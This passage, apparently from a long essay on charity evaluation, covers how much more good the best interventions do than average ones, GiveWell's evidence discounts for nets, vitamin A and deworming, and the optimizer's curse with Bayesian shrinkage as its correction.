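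Given all this, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field do 3 to 10 times as much good as the mean, with the lower end more likely, compared with 8 to 20 times in the raw data. Including interventions that nobody can measure in advance might widen the gap by another factor of 2 to 10. The first range is a judgement informed by data, but Todd admits that the second is mostly impression.

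### Comparing charities by the happiness they produce

The tables above mostly describe interventions, but donors give to charities. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025) compared charities directly in *Giving to others*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report*. They measured the cost per *WELLBY*, a one-point rise for one person for one year on a 0–10 scale of life satisfaction. They found 24 estimates from four groups of evaluators, including their own Happier Lives Institute, and plotted 19. The lowest cost was $9 per WELLBY, for a campaign by the charity Pure Earth against lead in Ghanaian cosmetics. The highest was $8,691, 942 times as much, for Football Beyond Borders, which combines football with tutoring and counselling in British schools.

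That figure compares the best with the worst. Plant and colleagues also compared group averages, which were $18 per WELLBY for the top five charities, all in poor countries, and $2,553 for seven British charities. The ratio is 142, but it depends heavily on the kind of average. If one charity produces a WELLBY for $100 and another for $10,000, their average cost is $5,050, yet a donor who splits $10,000 equally between them gets 50.5 WELLBYs, at about $198 each.

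The $2,553 figure is a simple average of costs, so the most expensive programmes affect it most. By the chapter's estimates, $1,000 spread equally over the British programmes would buy about 3.8 WELLBYs, while the same amount spread over the top five charities would buy about 63. On that basis, the top five do about 17 times as much good per dollar as the British programmes.

At the end of 2025, the Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* (2025) gave a much larger figure. It claims that the best charities have about 1,000 times the impact of "standard" ones, so $100 given to the best does as much good as $100,000 given to a standard one. The closest figure in the chapter is 942, but that compares the best charity plotted with the worst, Football Beyond Borders, rather than with a typical one. The Happier Lives Institute's blog post about the chapter (2025) also gives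 a factor of about 3,500, this time in comparison with guide dogs and help for homeless people, whose costs the institute had only roughly estimated.

The Happier Lives Institute has since updated the review to include 15 British charities instead of seven. It now uses geometric means, which average multiples instead of amounts, and finds a 66-fold gap in cost-effectiveness between the top five and the British charities. If the money were split equally among the charities in each group, the gap would be about 23-fold.

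Some of the gap may come from how the evaluators choose and assess charities. The Happier Lives Institute, which produced all of the top estimates, looks for the most cost-effective charities and counts benefits to other members of a household. The British evaluators mostly assessed charities that asked them to, and often assumed that benefits last one year. But the institute also discounts weak or less relevant evidence more than the others do. Differences in method can't explain the whole gap, because estimates also differ within each evaluator's own list, by a factor of 5 to 44 in the 2025 chapter. The top estimate, for Pure Earth, is among the least secure because it rests on studies without random assignment, whose relevance the institute rates as low.

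### What donors and experts guess

People who promote effective giving often claim that the best charities are 100 times as good as the average one. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, has moved away from that wording. Plant and colleagues know of no study that has tested the claim on a representative sample of charities, and their own sample isn't representative either. Much of the support for the claim comes from a survey by Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2020), which 80,000 Hours cites.

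Caviola's team asked people to compare the most cost-effective charity helping the world's poorest people with one of average cost-effectiveness, measured in lives saved. They asked the question in up to three ways, such as how much money the average charity would need to save as many lives as the best one could with $1,000.

| Respondents | Number | Median guess |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 to 2 times |
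| People on the Oxford University campus | 200 | 2 times |
| Members of the effective altruism community | 861 | 50 times |
| Experts in health economics, development and charity evaluation | 45 | 100 times |

The American sample also thought that the best charity could save a life for $100 and the average one for $150. Both guesses are far below any serious estimate. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) later asked 1,999 Americans a similar question, but about happiness and charities anywhere in the world. The average guess was a threefold difference.

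The surveys show convincingly that the public and the experts disagree, but they are weaker evidence that the experts are right. A quarter of the experts guessed 14 times or less, and the sample was small and partly recruited through other experts' suggestions. Todd points out that the question didn't specify whether "average" meant the median or the mean, and that experts may have had past results in mind. "The best charity" is also a narrower category than the top 2.5%. In the 2006 health table, the mean is more than four times the median, so an intervention 10 times as good as the mean is over 40 times as good as the median. Different definitions could explain much of the gap between Todd's figure and the experts'.

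The guesses affect how people allocate money, at least in hypothetical choices. In another experiment, Caviola's team asked 423 Americans either to give an imaginary $100 entirely to the more cost-effective of two charities or to split it 60–40. Of those told that the better charity was 100 times as effective, 56% gave it everything, compared with 38% of those told it was 1.5 times as effective and 37% of those given no number.

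### Tomasik's case for smaller differences

Effective Altruism Concepts claims that some health donations can be thousands of times more effective than others, which is a stronger claim than the experts make. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that gaps this large are rare among reasonably promising charities, roughly the better half of those registered in the United States. He compares charities by the expected value of the next dollar donated, as someone would judge it after years of study, and assumes a single moral view.

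Tomasik first argues that side effects can narrow the gap between charities. A health charity also trains staff, contributes to research and draws donors' attention to poor countries, and a charity that excels at its main aim is unlikely to excel equally at everything else. Suppose one charity scores 1,000 on its main aim and another scores 1. On three side effects, the first scores 10, 40 and −20, and the second scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147.

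Donations are also replaceable, since an outstanding charity can often raise the money elsewhere. One donor's contribution may therefore change little. Tomasik says that searching for good charities is partly like engineering, where a better design stays better, and partly like investing, where a bargain disappears once others notice it.

People and ideas move between causes too. If 5% of the people who join one cause later move to a second, recruiting for the first is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the second, even if the first cause achieves nothing itself. That alone would keep the ratio between the two near 20, unless movement in the other direction offsets it.

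Tomasik also argues that one's own model may be wrong. If a calculation makes one charity look astronomically better than the rest, it may have left something out. An idea that nobody else has funded may have a flaw that others saw, and an idea that came easily to one person will probably occur to someone else soon.

The last argument is that because people often reason alike, one person's choice implies something about the choices of many others, including people in the far future. An act with small direct effects could therefore matter a great deal. Tomasik admits that these implications are hard to work out and could be good or bad.

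Tomasik suspects that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about 5 times within a field. He accepts exceptions, such as charities whose total effect is almost zero and a few that are briefly far ahead. Gaps may also persist where donors have different values, because supporters of a cathedral won't move their money to medical research when shown a higher return.

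Tomasik's argument is not based on a dataset, and its example depends on the numbers chosen. The weaker charity's side effects total 6, which is six times its main effect, while the stronger charity's side effects total 3% of its main effect. If the weaker charity's side effects had totaled −0.5, its overall effect would have been 0.5, and the ratio between the two charities would have risen from 1,000 to 2,060. Tomasik concedes that side effects matter less when one benefit dominates, as saving lives may for a health charity.

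Replaceability depends on other donors looking for the best charities, and the surveys suggest that most people see little reason to look. GiveWell rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25x and cash transfers at 3x to 4x, which also suggests a six- to eightfold gap in cost-effectiveness that donations have not yet closed.

Tomasik's claim is about the size of charities' effects, not their direction, so most charities could still be much worse than the best even if the ratios are smaller. The essay gives the example of Homeopaths Without Borders, whose remedies have no medical effect. If 5% of its donors would otherwise have given to a legitimate health charity, then on that count alone a dollar to the homeopaths does 5% as much harm as a dollar to the health charity does good. Eight years after writing the essay, Tomasik still thought it basically correct and added that many charities may do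 net harm.

The ratio matters to fundraisers as well as donors. Tomasik imagines a charity that can raise either $500 from people who would not otherwise give or $600 from people who already support another charity. The $600 is better only if the fundraiser's charity does more than six times as much good per dollar as the other one. At five times, moving the $600 is worth as much as $480 of new money, and at ten times it is worth $540. Tomasik's figure of 5 within a field is below six, while Todd's range of 3 to 10 times the mean includes values above and below it.

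## How doubts about evidence become numbers in an estimate

GiveWell builds most of its cost-effectiveness models from three quantities: the size of a problem, the effect of an intervention on it, and the cost of delivering the intervention. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that these quantities are multiplied together. If the assumed effect is 20% too large, the final estimate is too. An evaluator can therefore express doubt about an effect by entering a smaller number for it.

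### A model for mosquito nets

In December 2024, GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for about 35 million insecticide-treated nets in four African countries. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, named after the charity that buys the nets, sets out the estimate for Nigeria. The table applies this estimate to an arbitrary $1 million.

| Step | GiveWell's figure | Running result |
|---|---|---|
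| Cost per child under five who gets to sleep under a net | $20.20 | 49,500 children |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 extra children |
| Years of effective protection | 1.2 | 46,200 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 0.68% | 314 expected deaths |
| Share of those deaths that nets prevent | 55% | about 170 deaths averted |
| Value of averting one death under five | 116 units | 6x |
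| Share of all modelled benefits that these deaths make up | 50% | 12x |
| Benefits and downsides outside the model | +53% | 18.4x |
| Doubts about the charity's delivery | −4% | 17.6x |
| Other funders' money that the grant displaces | −15% | 15x |

Campaigns usually take place every three years, but nets protect for much less time because they tear, go missing and lose their insecticide. In these states the money also mostly brings campaigns forward, from one every 48 to 55 months to one every 40. GiveWell credits it with about a third less protection than if the campaigns would never have happened without it.

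The last row adjusts for what other funders might have done. GiveWell thought there was a 20% chance that another funder would have paid for the Nigerian nets. It cut the estimate by only 15%, because that funder would have spent the money it saved on something else useful. GiveWell rates the average programme of the Global Fund, the largest malaria funder, at about 5x.

Preventing deaths among younger children accounts for half of the 15x, or 7.5x, which is just below the 8x bar that GiveWell used at the time. Adding deaths prevented among older children and adults brings the figure to 10.5x, which would have been enough for the grant to pass. The rest comes from an expected rise in income when protected children grow up, and GiveWell calls the evidence for that rise speculative.

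### How doubt enters a single input

Several of the inputs in the table are the results of smaller calculations. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) shows how the effect on malaria comes about, using Uganda as its example. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, reviewed randomised trials and found 45% fewer malaria cases in places that received nets. Only about 70% of people in those trials used their nets, so the effect of actually sleeping under one is 45 ÷ 70, or 64%. GiveWell then makes three cuts:

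0.64 × 0.89 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51.

The 0.89 adjusts for mosquitoes that have become resistant to insecticide since the trials. One 0.95 is for *internal validity*, whether the trials measured the true effect on the people in them. GiveWell has no specific complaint about these trials, but it expects published studies to overstate effects more often than they understate them. The other 0.95 is for *external validity*, whether the effect would be the same somewhere else. That cut is small because the model already adjusts separately for resistance, wear and lower net use, and a large cut would count those doubts twice.

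Doubt can also raise an estimate. International figures put a young Ugandan child's yearly risk of dying directly of malaria at 0.24%. Malaria also weakens children who then die of something else, so GiveWell adds 0.75 of these indirect deaths for every direct one, which brings the risk to about 0.41%. To choose 0.75, GiveWell considered the net trials, which implied up to 1.5, malaria experts, who suggested 0.5 to 1, and its own work on water treatment, which suggested 2.7 for other infections. Since about 70% of Ugandan children already slept under nets, the risk for a child without one is higher, at 0.64%. The guess of 0.75 raises the estimate by 75%, far more than the two 5% cuts lower it.

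Estimates of death rates from different sources can differ by more than a factor of two. For the 2024 grant, GiveWell began averaging several sources instead of relying mainly on one, and its figure for Chad rose by 72%. Figures for single provinces were noisier. GiveWell moved each one halfway towards the national average in Chad and Zambia, and three quarters of the way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where it had less data. If raw data put a province's death rate 40% above the national average, the model would count it as 20% above in Zambia and 10% above in the DRC. This adjustment is a form of shrinkage, and GiveWell chose its size by judgement rather than with a formula.

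### Grades without numbers

Other fields sort evidence into levels and leave readers to work out how much to adjust an estimate. In medicine, panels that write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, disagree with each other, cover different patients from those in question, involve too few people, or seem to leave out unpublished results. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

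A GRADE rating is a judgement of how likely the true effect is to be close to the estimate. Reviewers can be highly certain that a drug does almost nothing, so a high rating is not a recommendation. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence for one drug may be rated high for pain and low for survival. Panels decide separately whether to recommend the treatment, and side effects, patients' preferences and cost affect only that decision.

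The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that summarises research for schools, rates each teaching approach on its cost, the strength of its evidence, and its average effect in extra months of progress. A head teacher can see that an approach is cheap, promising and poorly tested, which a single grade would not show. But the ratings don't show whether a gain of four months based on weak evidence is better than a gain of two months based on strong evidence. The months are also an average over many schools, so a particular school may gain more or less.

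*Smart Buys*, a series of reports by a panel of education researchers that the World Bank helped to convene, does make that trade-off. The panel sorts ways of improving schooling in poorer countries into tiers such as "great buys", "good buys", "promising but limited evidence", "effective but relatively expensive" and "bad buys". The tiers give a ministry a direct answer, and the names of the lower ones partly explain it. But the ministry doesn't learn how much better one great buy is than another, or whether a good buy would work better in its own country than a great buy that suits other places.

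An evidence grade does not determine how much to reduce an estimate. Suppose a reviewer graded our four invented programmes by precision and put D at the top and B at the bottom. A donor who saw only the grades would choose D, at 7x, over B, at 20x. A donor who also saw the estimates would still have to decide how much to reduce B's. Halving it would put B at 10x, level with A, and cutting it by 30% would put B at 14x, level with C.

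### The evidence discount

An *evidence discount* sets that exchange rate by multiplying a study's reported effect by the share of it that the evaluator believes. The table lists some of GiveWell's discounts, as of 2023, for doubts about the studies themselves.

| Reported effect | Share kept | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming raises adult income | 13% | one Kenyan trial |
| Averting childhood malaria raises adult income | 30% | two studies of past eradication campaigns |
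| Vitamin A prevents child deaths | 74% | many trials, mostly old |
| Nets prevent malaria | 95% | many consistent trials |
| Seasonal malaria drugs prevent malaria | nearly all | several consistent trials |

GiveWell makes its smallest adjustment for doubts about the evidence to the seasonal drugs, which health workers give to young children in the months when malaria spreads most. It judged that the researchers had run the trials well, few participants had dropped out, and the results were consistent. It also understood how the drugs save lives.

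GiveWell was less sure about vitamin A. Many of those trials took place before researchers commonly registered their plans, a practice that makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. Vitamin A should save lives mainly by preventing measles and diarrhoea, but its measured effects on those diseases were too small to explain the fall in deaths. Researchers cannot ethically withhold treatment for severe malnutrition at random, so the evidence comes from comparisons that may overstate its benefits, and GiveWell discounted it steeply.

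Deworming has the heaviest discount. In the Kenyan trial, adults who had received more deworming as children had incomes roughly 11% higher, averaged over three later surveys. GiveWell would have expected a gain of about 1% without the trial. After taking the trial into account, it settled on about 1.4%, which is 13% of the reported gain (or 1.3% where GiveWell rounds the reported gain to 10%). Nobody has reproduced the result elsewhere, and the pills had only modest effects on steps that might lead to higher earnings, such as years of schooling.

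GiveWell's estimate moved only about 4% of the way from its prior to the trial's result, so the discount depends mostly on the prior. Someone who expected a gain of 3% before the trial and gave the trial the same weight would have ended at about 3.3%, more than twice GiveWell's estimate. GiveWell reached its estimate by informal judgement instead of a formal Bayesian calculation.

The 13% applies only to the people in the trial. Children with lighter infections have less to gain, which partly explains why GiveWell's staff used only 1% to 2% in 2016.

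Doubts that aren't about the trial can matter as much. SoGive, a charity research group, spent about 200 hours on the case for deworming. Its report *Economic losers* argued that some of the higher earnings may come at the expense of other workers competing for the same jobs. Together with a few smaller changes, this lowered the estimate for deworming to 6x to 10x, against GiveWell's 12x to 19x. Discounting the measured effect would not have accounted for these losses, because the people in the trial could really have earned more while others earned less.

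### Will the result carry over?

GiveWell has spent years revising its vitamin A estimate, and its doubt about the studies themselves has shrunk. Two statisticians, Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek, had found signs that researchers left disappointing vitamin A trials unpublished, and their correction halved the estimated effect. GiveWell responded by keeping only the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths, since trials that big are hard to hide. Two experienced vitamin A researchers, Keith West and Reynaldo Martorell, also told GiveWell they were confident that no unpublished ones existed. GiveWell now makes no deduction for publication bias.

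GiveWell has grown more doubtful that the trial result applies to today's programmes. It now expects a median fall in deaths of 4% across the places it models, about a fifth of the 19% in the trials. One reason is that vaccination has made measles much rarer. Another is that a dose lasts about four months, and current programmes give one every six months, while the trials gave one every five on average. Allowing for the longer gap cut the estimated effect by 17%.

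Local data can be a weak guide even when they exist. In a 2021 survey in Nigeria, 54% of young children lacked vitamin A by one blood marker and 1.2% by another. GiveWell combined the two results, which greatly lowered its estimate for Nigeria, and is paying for a study of why they differ. A new trial of vitamin A capsules would resolve more of the doubt, but in most places it would need over a million children, and researchers couldn't ethically take capsules away from children who already receive them.

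The estimate for vitamin A was still 25x for the latest grant, compared with about 9x in 2017. GiveWell's Stephan Guyenet warns that the two models are hard to compare because the older one did not separate locations. Part of the rise may come from choosing better locations.

Eva Vivalt examined several hundred evaluations of about 20 types of development programme and found that a typical result differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier programmes had raised school attendance by 10 percentage points on average, the next one could easily raise it by 20 points or not at all. Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after allowing for sample size.

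That second finding supports a discount, because governments often take over programmes that charities or researchers first tested. In some net trials, staff visited homes to encourage people to use and mend their nets. National campaigns do nothing so intensive, so GiveWell assumes that people use nets 10% less than they did in the trials. But a discount only corrects an average shortfall. If programmes are equally likely to have effects of 0, 10 or 20 points, a funder can't use a discount to predict which effect the next village will get.

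Before making its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the DRC, GiveWell checked the nets' effect there. Provinces hold their net campaigns at different times, so staff could compare nearby households on either side of a provincial border where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* (2026) reports that infections and child deaths were both lower where the campaign was recent. Neighbouring provinces may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a trial. But it comes from the country that will receive the nets, and it supported the effect GiveWell was already using, a fall of 24% to 56% in malaria deaths depending on the location.

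### Chad and Nigeria

Researchers measure insecticide resistance by exposing wild mosquitoes to insecticide and counting how many die. GiveWell averaged the results by country and put the averages into its model without further adjustment. In 2023, this reduced the estimated effect of nets to 41% of its full value in Chad and 86% in neighbouring Nigeria. With everything else equal, a dollar spent on nets therefore seemed to do less than half as much good in Chad as in Nigeria.

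GiveWell's worksheet *Insecticide resistance adjustment including PBO and other Dual AI nets* bases its figure for Chad on little data. Many newer nets contain PBO, a chemical that helps insecticide work on resistant mosquitoes. The figures for these nets come from paired tests with and without PBO, 203 pairs in Nigeria but only 8 in Chad. PBO raised the share of mosquitoes that died from 69% to 93% in Nigeria's tests and from 43% to 55% in Chad's.

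Part of the gap reflected a real difference in the nets GiveWell expected the two countries to get. It assumed that 30% of the nets in Chad and all of those in Nigeria would contain PBO. But on the worksheet's other figures, Chad's reduction would still have been above 50% if every net had contained PBO, so most of the gap came from the tests.

An older GiveWell worksheet, *Insecticide resistance adjustment, not taking into account PBOs*, used a different set of tests. The share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 2% to 100% across nine sites in Chad, and from 0% to 100% across 54 sites in Nigeria. Researchers had not picked the sites at random. For standard nets, the older worksheet gives a reduction of 37% in Chad and 20% in Nigeria, and the newer one gives 62% and 22%. Chad's figure changed much more than Nigeria's, as one would expect of an average over a few scattered results.

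The 59% reduction came from taking a noisy measurement at face value, not from caution. GiveWell said that it might have sent too little money to Chad as a result, and that it should have moved each country's average towards a regional one, since data on mosquitoes in Nigeria are also evidence about mosquitoes across the border. It had made a similar mistake with rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. Dividing one set of modelled deaths by another implied that the virus caused 36% of young children's diarrhoea deaths in the Nigerian state of Bauchi but only 2% in the Indian state of Bihar. The Bihar figure is hard to believe, because the vaccine cut severe rotavirus illness by 54% in an Indian trial.

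GiveWell has since updated the resistance figure for Chad, and the 2024 grant included $25.9 million for nets there. GiveWell's reviewers had meanwhile concluded, in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, that its assumptions about resistance and net durability were out of date.

### Can anyone check a discount?

Nobody can observe the true effect of deworming on income, so nobody can say whether keeping 13% of the estimated effect is too harsh or too generous. Critics can fairly object that such a number is an opinion, and that multiplying by it makes the opinion look like a measurement. A different method can also give a different answer from the same evidence.

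Researchers can estimate how many children's lives water treatment saves either directly, from trials that counted deaths, or indirectly, from its effect on diarrhoea. For a Kenyan programme that puts chlorine dispensers at water sources, GiveWell's direct estimate was a 6.1% fall in deaths, which it capped at 5.6% based on the indirect evidence. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present instead averaged the two kinds of evidence, giving more weight to the more precise one, and got 4.6%. According to *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest and water quality interventions*, a blog post by a researcher who had worked on a review of the water trials, Romer and Romer Present's figures would have given 8% if they had used the indirect evidence only as a ceiling. The researcher questions an average that puts three quarters of the weight on indirect evidence, but offers no agreed way to choose between the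 methods.

GiveWell accepts most of the objection. It says it doesn't know whether its discounts bring its estimates closer to the truth, and that for most inputs it never will. But it argues that the alternatives need judgement too. A formal calculation would require a prior for every input, and those priors would be just as subjective, although writing them down might make the models more consistent. GiveWell also finds it easier to judge whether an effect of deworming on income is plausible than whether a final multiple is. Discounting inputs one at a time lets readers see each guess and replace any they disagree with, such as the 13%.

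Making the discounts visible is useful, but it doesn't make the guesses right. Leaving the discount out would mean entering 100%, which is also a guess and in this case a much worse one. An error that affected all programmes equally would do little harm, because it would leave their ranking unchanged. Errors that affect one programme more than another are the dangerous ones, and deworming has the most room for them because its discount is much larger than the rest.

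Separate evaluators can disagree less than the objection suggests. Coefficient Giving considers GiveWell more sceptical than itself about evidence but more willing to count side benefits such as higher incomes. In 2022 it estimated that its own method rated the same grants only 18% higher on average than GiveWell's did. The average may hide larger disagreements over single grants, and two funders who read the same studies may share the same mistakes.

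Evaluators can test some inputs afterwards. For the 2024 nets grant, GiveWell recorded a 70% chance that a later review would put it above 10x. It also gave even odds that its estimate of malaria deaths in these countries would change by more than 25% within two years. Writing forecasts down in advance makes it harder to explain away errors, but checking them requires good records. When GiveWell looked back at its support for deworming in India, the charity's data and the government's disagreed widely, and nobody had surveyed beforehand how many children were already getting pills. GiveWell says in its *Lookback* (2026) that it now gives priority to collecting such data at the start. Even perfect records would show only how many children took the pills, so they could not test the 13% figure, which concerns the pills' effect on earnings decades later.

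An unverifiable discount matters more when a programme is close to the funding bar. The Nigerian nets, at 15x against a bar of 8x, would have passed even if the estimate had been almost twice as high as it should be. Deworming in Lagos was much closer to the bar, which was 10x at the time. GiveWell had estimated it at 9.9x, but lowered this to 8.9x to allow for the income gain fading over time, as Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell explained in reply to readers. If nearly all of deworming's benefit comes through income, keeping 15% of the trial result instead of 13% would have put Lagos above the bar, and no existing evidence can show which percentage is more accurate.

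## Why the highest estimate is usually too high, and how to correct it

Even if an evaluator discounts every input fairly, the programme at the top of its list will usually do less good than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this tendency its name.

Suppose three programmes each do exactly 10 times as much good as the benchmark, and an evaluator estimates each one with a standard error of 4. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that each programme's errors average zero. But at least one estimate will usually be too high, and the programme with the largest overestimate ranks first. The highest of the three estimates averages about 13.4x, although a donor who funds that programme gets only 10x.

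The more options you compare, the more you tend to overrate the one that looks best. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, so the option that looks best is overrated by 0.85 on average. With thirty equal options the figure is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). If thirty programmes all did 10x and the standard error were still 4, the best-looking one would appear to do about 18x on average.

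Real options differ in quality, which weakens the optimizer's curse. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are equally spaced. When the spacing is one standard error, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.54 standard errors. When the spacing is two standard errors, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time and overrates the chosen one by 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the overrating because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than that paper reported.

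Errors that all the options share don't contribute to the winner's curse, because they leave the ranking unchanged. If three quarters of the error variance in the 10x example were shared, the winner would be overestimated by an average factor of 1.7 instead of 3.4.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is too much optimism, not bad choices. Similarly, the lowest bidder for a building contract has probably underestimated the cost, and so tends to lose money. When the estimates are equally noisy, the highest one is still the best bet. But over-optimism can lead to a bad choice when a funder compares the winner with something outside the list, such as a funding bar, or when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisier ones are more likely to be far too high by chance.

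### A hundredfold error near the top of the table

Choosing the highest estimate favours any error that makes a programme look better, including a plain mistake. The 2006 *Disease Control Priorities* table listed treatment for soil-transmitted worms at $3.41 per DALY, or about 293 DALYs averted per $1,000. Only hygiene promotion ranked higher. An article in *The Lancet* and several charity evaluators cited the figure.

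GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet behind the estimate, which GiveWell obtained after corresponding with six scholars over several months. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from preventing one symptom, a lasting impairment of thinking and coordination that roundworm can cause in children. The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of this impairment as having it, though only about 5% would, which made the number of cases 20 times too high. It also applied a figure meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which inflated the cases almost fivefold again. And it gave the impairment a severity weight of 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness, instead of the correct 0.024, because someone had swapped two entries in a published table.

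With all five errors corrected, the cost was $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the uncorrected figure. That is about 3 DALYs per $1,000, below the table's median of 5. GiveWell thought the corrected cost was too high, partly because it left out long-term effects, and put its own best estimate at $30 to $80 per DALY.

The chapter had 18 authors, many leading experts on worms, but GiveWell concluded that no independent expert had checked the calculation. GiveWell chose to investigate this estimate partly because it ranked second. A hundredfold error in the other direction would have put a good intervention at the bottom of the table, where few people would have thought to check it.

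### The correction for noise

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the true cost-effectiveness of a group of programmes follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. An evaluator's estimate y of one programme is its true value θ plus an error, which follows a bell curve around zero with standard error σ. Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a prior on new evidence, says that the most probable θ is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

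(y − θ)² ÷ σ² + (θ − μ)² ÷ τ².

The first term grows as θ moves away from the estimate, and the second grows as θ moves away from the prior mean. The sum is smallest where (y − θ) ÷ σ² equals (θ − μ) ÷ τ². Solving for θ gives

posterior mean = μ + w × (y − μ), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

On a bell curve, the most probable value is also the mean. The weight w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. If half the variation is error, the evaluator should expect half of any programme's lead over the average to be error.

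We assume a prior mean of 5x and a τ of 4 for our four invented programmes, as if these values came from long experience with similar programmes.

| Programme | Estimate | Standard error | Weight w | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 9.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.14 | 7.07 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| D | 7 | 1 | 0.94 | 6.88 |

The order changes from B, C, A, D to C, A, B, D. Before the correction, we would expect $100,000 given to B to produce about 6,000 units of value. After it, we would expect about 2,100, compared with about 2,850 for C. The correction can also raise an estimate. A programme estimated at 2x with a standard error of 4 would move up to 3.5x, because chance probably made its estimate too low.

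If all four programmes had the same standard error, they would have the same w, so every estimate would move the same fraction of the way towards 5x. The gaps would shrink but the order would stay the same. If that standard error were 4, A would fall from 10x to 7.5x and still rank third, behind B and C. But a funder with a bar of 8x would fund A before the correction and reject it afterwards.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

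Holden Karnofsky applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). His opponents ranked charities by rough calculations alone, reasoning that a rough figure was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this rewarded ignorance. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they rank the options by these estimates, they will fund the research and let the child drown.

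His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating, to each beer's real ones. The first restaurant would score about 3.97 under that rule, and the second about 4.70.

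The beer formula is equivalent to the shrinkage formula. The weight on a beer's own reviews is v ÷ (v + m), where v is the number of reviews and m is the number of imaginary ones. This equals w if m is the variance among reviews of one beer divided by the variance in true quality between beers. Karnofsky pointed out that the site gave no reason for setting m at ten. The site could have estimated the right number from its millions of reviews, but charity evaluators have no comparable data.

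Karnofsky's most striking result concerns extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with a standard error also equal to X. The corrected value is

X ÷ (X² + 1).

A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. A donor who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that a claim of X was wrong would still value it at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as X increases. Karnofsky used this result to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money by threatening an absurdly large harm.

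The result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim and that the prior is a bell curve. If the standard error stayed at 1, a claim of 10 would shrink to 5 and a claim of 100 to 50. The result also changes when errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, as they often do for cost-effectiveness. If w is 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, a claim of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 10 times, and a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to 100 times. Larger claims shrink by a larger factor but always rank above smaller ones.

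Toby Ord, who helped found Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that estimates should be adjusted towards a prior. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, should expect a lower score on the next. But Ord thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value, which few people dispute, with the mistake of calculating it from unadjusted figures. He also thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like Pascal's mugging.

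The 2006 health table offers a rough test of the correction. On a logarithmic scale, if half of the variance in its estimates was error, each estimate should move halfway to the median. Deworming would drop from 293 to about 38 DALYs per $1,000, or $26 per DALY. This is close to the $30 to $80 that GiveWell reached after months of work, and the correction requires no knowledge of the spreadsheet. Mosquito nets would drop from 90 to about 21 DALYs per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 estimate was about 6. The correction moves both figures in the right direction but not far enough. Both are among the table's best-known overestimates, so they can't show how well it works for a typical entry.

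### Two thousand trials

A larger invented example shows how much good a funder can lose by ignoring differences in noise. A government agency runs randomised trials of 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each trial is unbiased with a standard error of 1. The weight on each trial's result is then 0.5, so the agency should expect an intervention that scored 4 in its trial to have a true quality of 2.

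Now suppose that 1,000 of the trials are much noisier, with a standard error of 3. Their weight is 0.1, so a score of 10 implies a true quality of 1, better than about 84% of interventions. If the agency can fund ten interventions and picks those with the highest scores, almost certainly all ten will come from the noisy trials, and their true quality will average about 0.8. If it corrects the scores first, it will pick ten from the precise trials, with an average true quality of about 1.9, more than twice as high, without running another trial.

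Even if the interventions in the noisy trials were better by one standard deviation on average, the ten most promising of them would be only about as good as the ten most promising from the precise trials.

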